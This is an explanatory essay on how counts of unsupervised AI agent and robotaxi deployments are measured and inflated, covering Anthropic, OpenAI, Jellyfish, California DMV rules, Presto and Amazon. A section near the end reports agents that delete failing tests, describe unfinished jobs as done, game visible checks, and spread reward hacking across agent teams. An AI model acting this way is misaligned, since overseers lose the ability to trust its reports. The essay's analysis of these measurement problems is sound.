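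The study found that, among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest category of tasks doubled. gentic.news reports that success on the hardest open-ended tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May 2026.

The number of interventions per session would also fall if sessions became shorter. Interventions per hundred actions would be a better measure of how much help the agent needed, and could be compared with the rates for warehouse robots, which are calculated per pick.

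### Does auto-approve measure trust or fatigue?

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of them, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as growing trust, but allows that some users were only changing a default setting to suit themselves.

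*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must keep approving an agent's requests stop checking what they approve. A typical 40-action session could bring up to 40 requests. A user who turns on auto-approve may have stopped reading the requests days earlier. In that case, the setting reflects fatigue, and the manual approvals before it provided little oversight.

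Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that supervising an automated system erodes the skills that supervision requires. People lose skill at tasks they rarely do themselves, and they lose track of what a system is doing when they rarely have to intervene. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the operator is least prepared when intervention is most needed. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

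In Anthropic's data, users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. If experienced users had stopped watching, we would expect them to interrupt less. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each action, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

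The interruptions are good evidence that many experienced users still watch some of the time, but not that they pay more attention per minute. If experienced users' turns last 1.8 times as long, the same rate of interruption per minute would account for roughly the whole rise from 5% to 9% of turns interrupted. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with catching mistakes. About 32% supplied missing context or corrections, 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user already had enough help to continue alone. Selection may also affect the comparison, because people who distrusted the tool could have left before their 750th session.

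To Anthropic, the fall from 5.4 interventions to 3.3 suggests that the agent needs less help. Mitchell and colleagues, however, warn that people who disagree with an agent less and less may be giving in to it. The doubled success rate supports Anthropic's interpretation, since careless supervision should not have improved the results. But Claude judged the outcomes in this study, and the evidence would be stronger if people had judged them.

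As a more direct test, Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output and seeing whether the user catches them. Users who caught 90 of 100 planted errors would really be supervising the agent even with auto-approve on, while users who caught 20 would be supervising it mostly in name even with auto-approve off. They also suggest checking whether people spend longer reviewing complex work than simple work, since a user who spends three seconds on either is probably not reading it.

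Critics of this position expect people to learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen. Theirs is a position paper that draws much of its evidence from other kinds of automation, so it can't show how many Claude Code users are fatigued. It does establish that the auto-approve rate measures permission but not attention. A session with auto-approve on shouldn't count as unsupervised unless other evidence shows that nobody was watching.

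### The deployment overhang

Anthropic infers from its data that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It has two main reasons. The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, whereas they should have jumped with each new model if capability alone set the limit. Anthropic's staff also got better results while intervening less.

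Neither observation proves that there is an overhang of unused capability. The chart of turn lengths shows seven-day averages, and people take time to learn what a new model can do, so a sudden gain in capability could still appear as a gradual rise. The staff results are equally consistent with an overhang and with steady improvement in the model, because a better agent succeeds more often and needs less help even if none of its capability ever went unused. A researcher would demonstrate an overhang by giving the same model similar tasks with more freedom and with less, and checking whether the results held up.

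The study also compares its turn lengths with METR's estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes, while the time horizon is nearly five hours. As Anthropic points out, the two numbers measure different things, so the sevenfold gap (294 ÷ 42) is not a measure of overhang.

| | Time horizon | Turn length |
|---|---|---|
| What the clock measures | How long a skilled person would take | How long the agent runs |
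| Which tasks | Test tasks | Whatever users ask for |
| Success | 50% | Any outcome, including failure |
| Human input during the work | None | Ends the turn |
| Cost of failure | None in the real world | Falls on the user |

If Claude takes 40 minutes to do work that would take a person five hours, the usage data records a 40-minute turn. At that speed, even if users gave Claude the longest jobs it could manage, the human working time would be 7.5 times the recorded turn length.

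The success rate a user needs matters just as much. On the illustrative curve used earlier, Opus 4.5's time horizon falls from 4.9 hours to about three minutes (4.9 × 60 ÷ 99) for a user who needs the agent to be right 99% of the time.

For work at that standard, many people may already be giving agents too much freedom. Whether there is an overhang therefore depends on the job and on how serious a failure would be. Newer tests can't easily settle the question, because capabilities are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If the overhang is real, usage could grow quickly without any better model, which matters for forecasting.

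### Who makes the decisions

The June study of 400,000 sessions measures autonomy by who makes the decisions. Anthropic used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute them to Claude or to the user. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Looking only at execution would make these agents seem highly autonomous, although their role in planning is closer to an assistant's.

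How much an agent does per instruction also depends on the user. Claude took about 5 actions per prompt with novices at the task and 12 with experts. It took about 8 when the user kept control of execution, and 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. A rise in actions per prompt could therefore come from better models or from more knowledgeable users.

The study has a useful measure of finished work, which it calls verified success. The session must achieve what the user wanted, in the classifier's judgment, and there must be hard evidence such as tests that pass or saved code that matches the request. Sessions by people in software occupations met this standard about 30% of the time, and sessions by others about 26%. Anthropic left out the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal, so the 400,000 sessions imply roughly

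400,000 × 92.3% × 26% ≈ 96,000
400,000 × 92.3% × 30% ≈ 111,000

or about 100,000 verified successes. This assumes that sessions by people whose occupation Anthropic couldn't infer turned out much like the rest. A company that reported every session as a completed task would have inflated its total about fourfold by this standard. The standard is strict, however, and a session without hard evidence may still have gone well. Among users with at least intermediate expertise, more than 90% of sessions were at least partly successful.

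From October 2025 to April 2026, fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while operating software, which includes deploying it, rose from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in a deployment can reach customers immediately, so the average session probably carried higher stakes by the end of the period, but a session count would not show that increase.

The largest gap in both studies is the work they exclude. Anthropic's figures on turns and decisions come from interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with Claude. The June study leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and still plans to develop a way to measure. Agents that run without any conversation are the most likely to be unsupervised, so the best public data on software agents cover the work least likely to count toward unsupervised deployment volume.

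### An outside check from Jellyfish

Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that people trust its agents, so an independent data set is valuable. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code activity at companies that use Jellyfish's software with records from the code-hosting service GitHub. It confirms the general pattern, with a median of 1 minute, a 99th percentile of 27 minutes and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes.

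The medians are as close as Jellyfish's formula allows, because it adds one minute to every duration and so can't give a value below one minute. Jellyfish's longest turns are about twice as long as Anthropic's. The Jellyfish data include newer models, come only from companies and count idle gaps. Since a turn runs until just before the user's next input, it may also include time after the agent has finished. The unit is also inconsistent, as Jellyfish Research describes the percentiles as session lengths in one chart and similar figures as turn lengths in the next.

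Some of the longest runs involved very little work. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated tests, and another checked something every ten minutes without producing any output. Jellyfish Research concludes that long running times may partly reflect how slowly today's software projects build and test code. Faster test servers would then make the agents that use them appear less autonomous.

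Unlike Anthropic, Jellyfish saw turn length jump when a new model came out. After the release of Claude Opus 4.7, the 99.9th percentile turn rose above 150 minutes, then settled near 90, within the 70 to 100 minutes typical of Opus 4.6. The spike suggests that users test a new model's limits and then return to turns of the usual length. It also weakens the argument that smooth growth is evidence of an overhang.

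Jellyfish Research reports that long-running agents are more productive, since the longest 0.1% of turns led to 0.178 merged changes each, compared with 0.016 for the shortest 90%. That is an elevenfold difference per turn. Per hour of running time it disappears. The longest turns last at least 94 minutes, while the shortest 90% last no more than 8, the 95th percentile. If the turns linked to GitHub have similar lengths,

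Longest turns: 0.178 ÷ 94 × 60 ≈ 0.11 merged changes an hour at most
Shortest 90%: 0.016 ÷ 8 × 60 = 0.12 merged changes an hour at least

Long turns may still save labor, because the user can do something else while the agent works. A manager would want to know how many changes are merged per hour of human attention, which neither figure measures.

Jellyfish classes a turn as low-supervision if the human was active for no more than 30% of it. Only 9% of the shortest turns met that definition, compared with 83% of the longest. Much of this gap is due to turn length itself, because one minute of typing takes up half of a two-minute turn but only 1% of a 100-minute turn, even if the user is equally careful in both. Typing time also doesn't show whether someone was reading the screen.

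### OpenAI's completion rates

The success rate of tasks that people actually hand over is more informative than any of these volumes. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published on November 18, 2026, gives such rates for work that OpenAI researchers delegated to coding agents. EconoTimes gives the estimated shares completed without human intervention.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
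|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also varied by type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users.

An invented example shows what the denominator adds. Suppose researchers delegated 1,000 two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 5,000 in October.

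| | Delegated | Completed unaided | Left for someone to rescue or drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, at 23% | 1,000 | 230 | 770 |
| October, if the rate had stayed at 23% | 5,000 | 1,150 | 3,850 |
| October, at 46% | 5,000 | 2,300 | 2,700 |

A volume count would show fivefold growth in the second row even though the agents were no more reliable. The rate shows that the burden on researchers also changed. For each task the agents completed unaided, 3.3 needed help or failed in March, compared with 1.2 in October.

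A rate's weakness is that it depends on which tasks people delegate. If 20% of delegated tasks were monitoring and 80% were serving code, the rates above would give an average of 36%. If monitoring rose to 60%, the average would be 57% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that its researchers may have changed what they assign, so the doubling can't be attributed entirely to capability. Reporting each type of task separately, or holding the mix of tasks fixed, would solve much of this problem.

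*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also misreads the rates. It takes the 25% to mean that agents fail 75% of such coding tasks, but that 75% includes tasks that succeeded with help. OpenAI had reported in September that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If half of the successes in serving code also needed help, agents would have succeeded at 50% of those tasks overall and failed at 50%.

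The opposite mistake would be to count every unaided task as unsupervised. A researcher may have watched the whole run without needing to act, which the labeling rule treats as supervision. Another limit is the treatment of unclear results. The September analysis dropped tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November analysis did the same and a fifth of tasks were uncertain, a reported 46% would mean that between 37% and 57% of all delegated tasks succeeded unaided:

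Lowest: 46% × 80% ≈ 37%
Highest: 37% + 20% = 57%

The rates also depend on a classifier's judgment that the work succeeded, and agents sometimes report success falsely.

### Work that Claude "leads"

Anthropic publishes a different figure for its own research, the share of AI research and development that AI performs. This is the first of three measures proposed in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how much of each kind of work AI did, and a separate Claude model assigned an automation level. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February.

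OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% measure different things and should not be compared as success rates. OpenAI's figure is the share of delegated tasks that succeeded. Anthropic's is the share of all its research work, weighted by the human time that work represents, in which Claude was "leading", meaning that it did most of a task from a broad instruction while a human supervised. None of that 26% is therefore unsupervised, and Anthropic found no measured category of work in which Claude was fully autonomous.

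Humans do not look at most agent actions. According to IT之家, Anthropic's automatic monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sends about 50 of them to people. If only software monitors an agent, its work can count as unsupervised under the definition used here. Such an agent is still safer than one with no monitor at all, and operators should say which kind they run.

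### Why ten million users are not ten million tasks

Personal agents read a user's email, make bookings and buy things on the user's behalf. Their makers usually announce how many people have signed up, which is even further from a task count than sessions are. Suppose a company says that 10 million people have set up its agent. The number of jobs the agent finishes could be almost anything:

10 million accounts × 20% active × 5 jobs a week = 10 million jobs a week
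10 million accounts × 60% active × 30 jobs a week = 180 million jobs a week

Counting small automatic checks would widen the range again. An agent that checks an inbox every ten minutes makes 1,008 checks a week, so the 2 million active users in the first case would generate about 2 billion checks a week. Nobody supervises those checks, and hardly any of them matter. In Anthropic's February data, routine checks on whether a system was still running were among the tool calls that scored highest for autonomy, at 8.0 out of 10, but they scored 1.1 for risk.

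The signup total also doesn't show who made the final decision. A purchase is supervised if the agent finds a flight and the user presses "buy", but unsupervised if the agent buys the flight while the user sleeps. The 10 million signups include both kinds of user, as well as anyone who opened an account in the first week and never connected it to anything.

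## How counts get inflated, and the checks that catch it

A company that announces ten million signups may just be publishing the number it had. But once investors, managers or regulators reward a number, people have a reason to raise it without doing better work. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well when people use it as a target. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) applies this law to companies that rank their staff by how much AI they use.

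An operator under pressure to raise its count of unsupervised deployments could mislabel supervised tasks as unsupervised. It could also remove safety monitors from cars that still need them, which would keep the count accurate but make the service more dangerous.

### California's disengagement reports

An earlier measure of autonomy had this problem. Until April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars to report their miles and disengagements once a year. A disengagement meant switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required it, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

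Dividing miles by disengagements made companies easy to rank. For 2019, Claims Journal (2020) gave 13,219 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 12,221 for Cruise, a gap of 8%. If Cruise had decided that 8% of its disengagements didn't need reporting, its figure would have been about 13,280 (12,221 ÷ 0.92), ahead of Waymo's.

Companies had some discretion over which disengagements to report. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* warns that one company might report an event while another left out a nearly identical one. Even the state's documents differ on what the reporting rule covered. The Assembly's paper limits it to failures and safety takeovers, while the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* extends it to any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

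Companies also chose where to test. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, accused developers of avoiding cyclists and pedestrians, restricting pickup points and limiting maneuvers to keep disengagements down, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. He added that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other motorists, or as a precaution when the car could have coped. A company could improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before intervening, but that would make testing less safe.

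Most of these critics had to file the reports, so they had an interest in discrediting them. But Waymo objected too, even though it had the better figure in 2019. *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* notes that Waymo had publicized its improvement from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement. Yet the law firm Fenwick quotes a Waymo tweet saying the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into the company's technology.

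The reports were also incomplete because they covered only driving under testing permits and left out companies' commercial driving.

### What California put in their place

The DMV concluded that disengagement reports gave no meaningful insight into safety and dropped them in its new rules of April 28, 2026. Companies now report four other things instead.

| Measure | What a company must report | How it could keep the number low |
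|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because the system is malfunctioning or degraded | Class the takeover as precautionary |
| Immobilizations | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely | Keep sending advice until the car moves by itself |
| Hard braking, in tests only | A car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Brake slightly less hard, or test on slower roads |
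| Miles driven | The total, for testing and commercial service | Nothing to hide, but easy miles count as much as hard ones |

The first measure was a response to commenters on the draft rules, who warned that the old reports counted routine takeovers. It no longer penalizes cautious drivers. But the company still judges whether a takeover was a response to a failure, so it keeps some discretion, though less than before.

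The definition of an immobilization excludes most of the help that cars get. Of Waymo's 1,593 long stops in the San Francisco blackout, no more than 4% would count as immobilizations, because the rest ended without a retrieval. This gives an operator a reason to leave a car in the road while its remote staff try one more suggestion. The operator must report the length of the stop and the efforts made to move the car only if someone eventually drives or retrieves it. California's separate rule on stoppage events covers many of the other stops, so readers need both sets of figures.

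The reporting threshold for hard braking gives operators an incentive to keep their cars' braking within it. A car traveling at 45 mph that brakes at 4.9 m/s² stops in about four seconds and 41 meters, and its operator has nothing to report. A fall in hard-braking events reflects a real improvement if cars are detecting hazards sooner, but collisions may rise if engineers have only made the brakes gentler. The fall is therefore good news only if crash reports don't go up.

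These numbers also matter more to companies than disengagements did, because the DMV can now cut a company's fleet, hours or territory. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. Now that the DMV can respond in proportion to the problem, it will probably act more often, and companies will have more reason to stay below each threshold.

### Presto's drive-through orders

An accurate count of real transactions may not show who did the work. Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at fast-food drive-throughs. In January 2023 it told investors that the system had consistently achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%.

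The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the rate covered only intervention by restaurant staff. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes how the system worked at restaurants that used Presto's own software. Speech recognition turned the customer's words into text. A worker off-site, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order. The software then read a confirmation back to the customer.

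In the original version, a worker entered every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, needed a worker for about 70% of them. For 1,000 orders at the advertised rate, that gives:

Orders with no help from restaurant staff: 950
Orders with no human help anywhere, original version: 0
Orders with no human help anywhere, 2023 pilot: about 300

Presto's managers knew about the problem. In January 2023, one executive objected that investors hadn't heard that the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto began to disclose the off-site workers that October, after learning of the SEC's investigation. In November it said that over 70% of orders needed them, then explained a month later that this figure applied only to the few restaurants with the newest version. At most of the other restaurants, 100% of orders needed off-site workers.

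In January 2025 the SEC ordered Presto to cease and desist from further violations. After considering Presto's finances and cooperation, it imposed no fine. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. The order also covers Presto's failure to make clear that its largest customer's restaurants ran on another company's technology.

If Presto had also reported off-site worker-hours per 1,000 orders, the figure would have exposed the arrangement. A company can redefine "intervention", but it still has to pay the people who enter the orders. If each order took a minute of a worker's time, 1,000 orders would need about 17 hours of labor.

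The extreme form of relabeling is moving a worker from the counter to another country. Milder forms include announcing unsupervised rides when only a few cars in the fleet run without a monitor, as Tesla did in Austin. The check is always to ask about every person who worked on the task, regardless of location or employer. None of the seven self-driving companies that Senator Markey questioned would say how often remote staff step in.

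### Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

In shops with Amazon's Just Walk Out system, customers take what they want and leave, and the system uses cameras and sensors to calculate the bill. Amazon (2024) reported that these shops had sold more than 18 million items. People still dispute how much human work those sales involved.

The Information reported in May 2023 that, a year earlier, Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India labeling video to train its cashier-free checkout system and double-checking some transactions. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, citing the same reporting, gives a rate of about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022, against a target of 20 to 50. If that figure is right, the review rate was 14 to 35 times the target.

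The story got little attention until April 2024, when Amazon said it was removing the system from its US grocery stores. The reporter Theo Wayt complained in The Information's *What’s Behind Headlines About Amazon’s 'Just Walk Out' Feature* that the story then spread online in a distorted form. Many people came to believe that workers in India had watched shoppers live and rung up their purchases.

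Amazon denies this. Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, called the idea of people watching in real time "beyond ludicrous" in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech* (Del Rey, 2024). He said that staff had labeled a large share of early transactions in big stores to train the software, but not while it was producing receipts. He thought 700 in 1,000 sounded high. He also said that people review a small share of receipts, particularly when the software is unsure, but declined to give the percentage.

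Whether a sale counts as supervised depends on when a worker reviewed it. A sale was supervised if a worker had to confirm the bill before the customer received it, but not if the worker only labeled the video a week later to train the software. The reported 700 may combine both kinds of review, and some sales may have been reviewed more than once, so the figure doesn't show that 70% of sales were supervised, or that few were.

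Amazon could have settled the matter by publishing the share of receipts that a person checked before it sent them, separately from the share that staff labeled afterwards. The Presto case involved false statements to investors, but the public evidence on Amazon shows only that it advertised a sales count and withheld the number needed to interpret it.

### Easy work, split jobs and internal trips

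Vogt's complaint about curated routes applies to any deployment count. A robot that handles only rigid boxes, or an agent that gets only routine fixes, can build up a large total of unsupervised tasks. A reader can check for this by asking for results by area or type of task, and for the number of requests the operator turned away.

Splitting a job into smaller units is even easier because the work doesn't have to change. Anthropic reported studying 400,000 coding sessions, but it could have described them as 1.6 million turns or 16 million actions. A company that switched from sessions to actions between announcements could report fortyfold growth even if it did the same amount of work. The remedy is to count something the customer defines, such as a request or a paid invoice, and to use the same unit every year.

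Internal trips can enter a total by accident. In July 2022, Waymo corrected its mileage in three quarterly reports covering June 2021 to February 2022. According to the CPUC, the original figures included test driving and trips in cars that only Waymo employees could hail. Later corrections added trips that Waymo had left out, so it seems more likely that Waymo confused the categories than that it inflated its numbers on purpose. Readers can guard against either error by asking for a separate count of trips by outside customers.

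### Demand that someone else pays for

A subsidy doesn't make a task less autonomous. A free ride in a driverless taxi is still unsupervised, but it is weaker evidence that customers value the service or that the operator can afford to keep running it.

AI companies can create demand in a less obvious way. Roytburg points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have been encouraging their own employees to use a technology they have invested in heavily. Anthropic's rise in value accounted for nearly half of Amazon's recent profits. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, describes "circular activity" in which the same companies invest in their suppliers and customers. But Luria doesn't think these companies supply a disproportionate share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue, and he regards most of the demand as real.

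The useful number is usage by unaffiliated customers who pay full price. If a company offered discounts, it helps to know how many of the customers who received them stayed after the discounts ended.

### Missing milestones and missing denominators

A company that chooses when to publish can skip the bad months. Waymo published no new weekly figure for eight months after March 2026. The gap may have an innocent explanation, but the company's announcements alone wouldn't have shown that California rides fell 3% that summer. The state's quarterly filings showed the fall because they come out on fixed dates. Where no such filings exist, a long silence after a run of records is a reason to doubt that growth has continued at the same pace.

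A published count can be nearly useless without a denominator. Since 2021, federal regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated cars, but not the miles those cars drive. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo shares its mileage and other companies don't. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, could therefore calculate Waymo's injury crash rate in four cities, which was 81% below the human rate. It could not calculate rates for Waymo's rivals.

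The numerator of a rate can be inflated too. The Institute's researchers discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or were too minor for a police report. Dividing the raw total by Waymo's miles would have made its cars look worse than they were.

Companies also give regulators denominators but ask them to keep the data confidential. In its 2024 decision, the California Public Utilities Commission put off ruling on these confidentiality claims until companies had filed complete claims covering the new reporting categories. Meanwhile, the public sees redacted reports. Readers can't verify a rate if its denominator is unpublished, and a count of failures alone is not evidence about the rate.

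### Targets for token use

The clearest recent example of Goodhart's law is in software agents, where several large companies made token use a mark of status. A Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 colleagues by token use. They used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 708 million each. Gergely values these tokens at $900 million in *The Pulse*, using Anthropic's list prices, though Meta probably paid far less.

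Engineers told Gergely how they raised their totals. One at Microsoft asked an AI questions the documentation already answered and had it build features nobody intended to use. At Salesforce, a tracking tool showed a minimum expected spend, and staff met it by asking AI for projects unrelated to their jobs. Roytburg reports that Amazon employees ran trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking, even though the company had told them it wouldn't affect their performance reviews.

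An agent may well have built a discarded prototype without anyone watching. The prototype looks the same in a usage log as a feature that customers rely on, so any count of unsupervised tasks drawn from the log would include the wasted work.

Meta's leaderboard came down two days after the press reported on it. Meta told Fortune (2026) that the employee who ran it had decided to take it down. Fortune (2026) also reported that Amazon senior vice president Dave Treadwell asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

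Such targets can be useful when a tool is new. Luria argues that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. Shopify, an e-commerce company, found that its own leaderboard encouraged developers to experiment. It later renamed the board a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and began cutting off accounts when spending spiked. Its head of engineering also asks the heaviest users what they are building. Outsiders most need to copy that last step, because you can tell from a token total that people adopted a tool, but not what they got from it.

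### Jobs that are finished only on paper

An agent can also inflate a count on its own by reporting an unfinished job as done. It may delete a failing test, leave out part of the request or describe an error as a result. Earlier examples include the GPT-6 Astra experiment in which blank answers were presented as a finding, and the GPT-5.6 Sol test runs whose results depended on whether cheating counted as success.

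Automatic checks catch some inflated counts, but an agent that can see the check may find a way to satisfy it without doing the work. The better safeguard is for a person to inspect a random sample of the tasks reported as complete. Suppose an agent reports 1,000 completed tasks, and a reviewer finds that 12 of a random 100 are incomplete. The best estimate is then 880 real completions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 800 to 930.

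False completions may also cluster. Sumer Vaid, in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), found that agents that rarely cheat alone often start cheating after they see a teammate get away with it. A reviewer should therefore sample many separate teams, because one team's honesty is weak evidence of another's.

### Misleading numbers that nobody has gamed

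Growth can make a stable system look as if it is getting worse. If one ride in 100,000 ends in a serious failure, a service that gives 100,000 rides a week will average one such failure a week. If it grows to 500,000 rides a week, it will average five, and newspapers will report more failures even though each ride is as safe as before.

Federal crash data show the same effect. The California State Assembly paper lists 927 crashes that companies reported in the 12 months before June 2026. The three states with the most crashes have had 2,024 since 2021, so up to 46% of all crashes in those five years happened in the last year. That share is less alarming given how much driving increased. Waymo drove 42% of its first 221 million driverless miles in the six months to March 2026.

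When the mix of work changes, the average can improve even though every part of the service gets worse. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Rides, year 1 | Interventions per 1,000 rides, year 1 | Rides, year 2 | Interventions per 1,000 rides, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard city | 80,000 | 10 | 80,000 | 12 |
| Easy city | 20,000 | 2 | 320,000 | 3 |
| Both | 100,000 | 8.4 | 400,000 | 4.8 |

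The combined rates come from adding up the interventions:

Year 1: (800 + 40) ÷ 100,000 = 8.4 per 1,000
Year 2: (960 + 960) ÷ 400,000 = 4.8 per 1,000

The operator can truthfully announce that interventions per ride fell by 43% over the year, even though they rose by 20% in the hard city and 50% in the easy city. The overall average fell because the easy city's share of rides grew from a fifth to four-fifths.

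To remove the effect, apply the second year's rates to the first year's mix:

80% × 12 + 20% × 3 = 10.2 per 1,000

With the mix held constant, the rate rose by 21%. The error doesn't require manipulation, since expanding where driving is easiest is a sensible business decision. It can also hurt an operator. A company that improves in every city and then enters a much harder one may see its average get worse, and a regulator who looked only at the average would penalize it for taking on difficult work.

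### What to ask for beside any count

- The exact unit, the period it covers and any change in either since the last announcement.
- The number of tasks attempted, turned away and abandoned, as well as the number completed.
- The share of tasks in which any human watched, approved or helped, including contractors and remote staff, and the hours they worked.
- Results by city or type of task, with a comparison that holds the mix constant.
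- A separate total for outside customers who paid full price, without tests, employee trips or empty miles.
- The result of an independent check on a random sample of tasks reported as finished.
- A fixed publication schedule, with the bad quarters included.

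## How to test whether the count predicts anything

To test whether the deployment count is a leading indicator, a forecaster first has to choose the outcome it should predict. Someone other than the operator should measure that outcome, because two numbers from the same company can move together without either predicting anything.

| Possible outcome | How to measure it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
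| Wider operating domain | Regulators' approvals; cities and road types open to customers | A new city adds rides as soon as it opens, so the domain partly causes the count |
| Fewer human hours per task | Hours worked per 1,000 rides, including contractors | Operators seldom publish them |
| Effects on human workers | Human drivers' trips per hour and pay | Fuel prices, demand and the number of drivers affect them too |

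Human hours are the closest of these to autonomy, provided they cover support staff as well as remote agents.

The next step is to compare changes, not totals. Waymo's rides have risen for years, and so have many things unrelated to taxis, so totals will correlate with almost anything that grows. A simple test is

change in outcome = a + b × (its previous change) + c × (change in volume k quarters earlier)

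The count leads the outcome by k quarters if including the count from k quarters earlier makes predictions of the outcome in new quarters more accurate. The forecaster should then reverse the test and use past outcomes to predict the count. If this works equally well, there is no reason to treat the count, rather than the outcome, as the leading indicator.

### Why the data are thin

California has let Waymo charge for driverless rides only since August 2023. That gives 13 quarterly figures through September 2026, 12 changes between them, and 10 usable pairs if the lag is two quarters. With 10 pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A forecaster who tries nine different lags and reports the best has up to a 37% chance of finding a "significant" one in noise (1 − 0.95⁹), so the forecaster has to choose the lag in advance.

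Adding operators helps only a little because a few companies run most commercial robotaxis. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, cites an International Energy Agency estimate of about 8,000 commercial robotaxis worldwide, in roughly 20 cities, at the end of 2025.

Definitions also shift. Waymo's *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025) reports 15 million rides in 2025 and says annual volume "more than tripled". Two months later its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said it had quadrupled. Both can be true, but the 2024 total could then be anywhere from 3.75 million to nearly 5 million rides, depending on which statement is used.

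### The case that volume leads

Mawakana called early 2026 "an inflection point", according to Claims Journal (2026), and said that consumers were adopting the service while Waymo was making the case that it was safe. On this view, the number of rides shows how reliable the service is before that reliability affects wages or transport statistics. Mawakana was promoting Waymo, which had just raised $16 billion.

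According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, self-driving cars took so long partly because developers needed field trials to collect data for the next version of the software. In one example, idle Waymos crowded into a parking lot and honked at each other through the night, a problem few people would have thought to test for. If lessons from field use improve the software, volume could rise before capability does, regardless of anyone's confidence in the system, though the variety of the rides should matter more than their number.

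### The case that volume lags

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI's transformative effects will take decades because developing a capability is only the first step. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn to use them, and organizations and laws then adapt. Narayanan's slides of the same name, based on the essay, illustrate these stages with language models, AI code editors, people making simple apps and extreme personalization. Each stage can only move so fast, and better models don't remove the limits on the later ones.

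Narayanan's evidence includes reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In an interview published by O'Reilly, Narayanan cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that less than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and less than 7% of paying users had been using them on a given day. Most people hadn't changed their habits even though the capability was available.

Cost can hold back deployment too. Gridwise Analytics (2026), which tracks gig drivers' earnings, cites S&P Global projections that robotaxis probably need to charge about $1 a mile to be profitable at scale, compared with about $3.25 for human rideshare. S&P expects robotaxis to overtake human rideshare in the US no earlier than about 2041.

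Narayanan and Kapoor write in a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that benefits and risks arrive when AI is deployed. A deployment count measures early adoption, which in their scheme comes after capability and before wider adaptation. Using ride counts to anticipate changes in taxi drivers' work is therefore consistent with their argument, but Narayanan and Kapoor would object to using the counts to anticipate what AI will be able to do.

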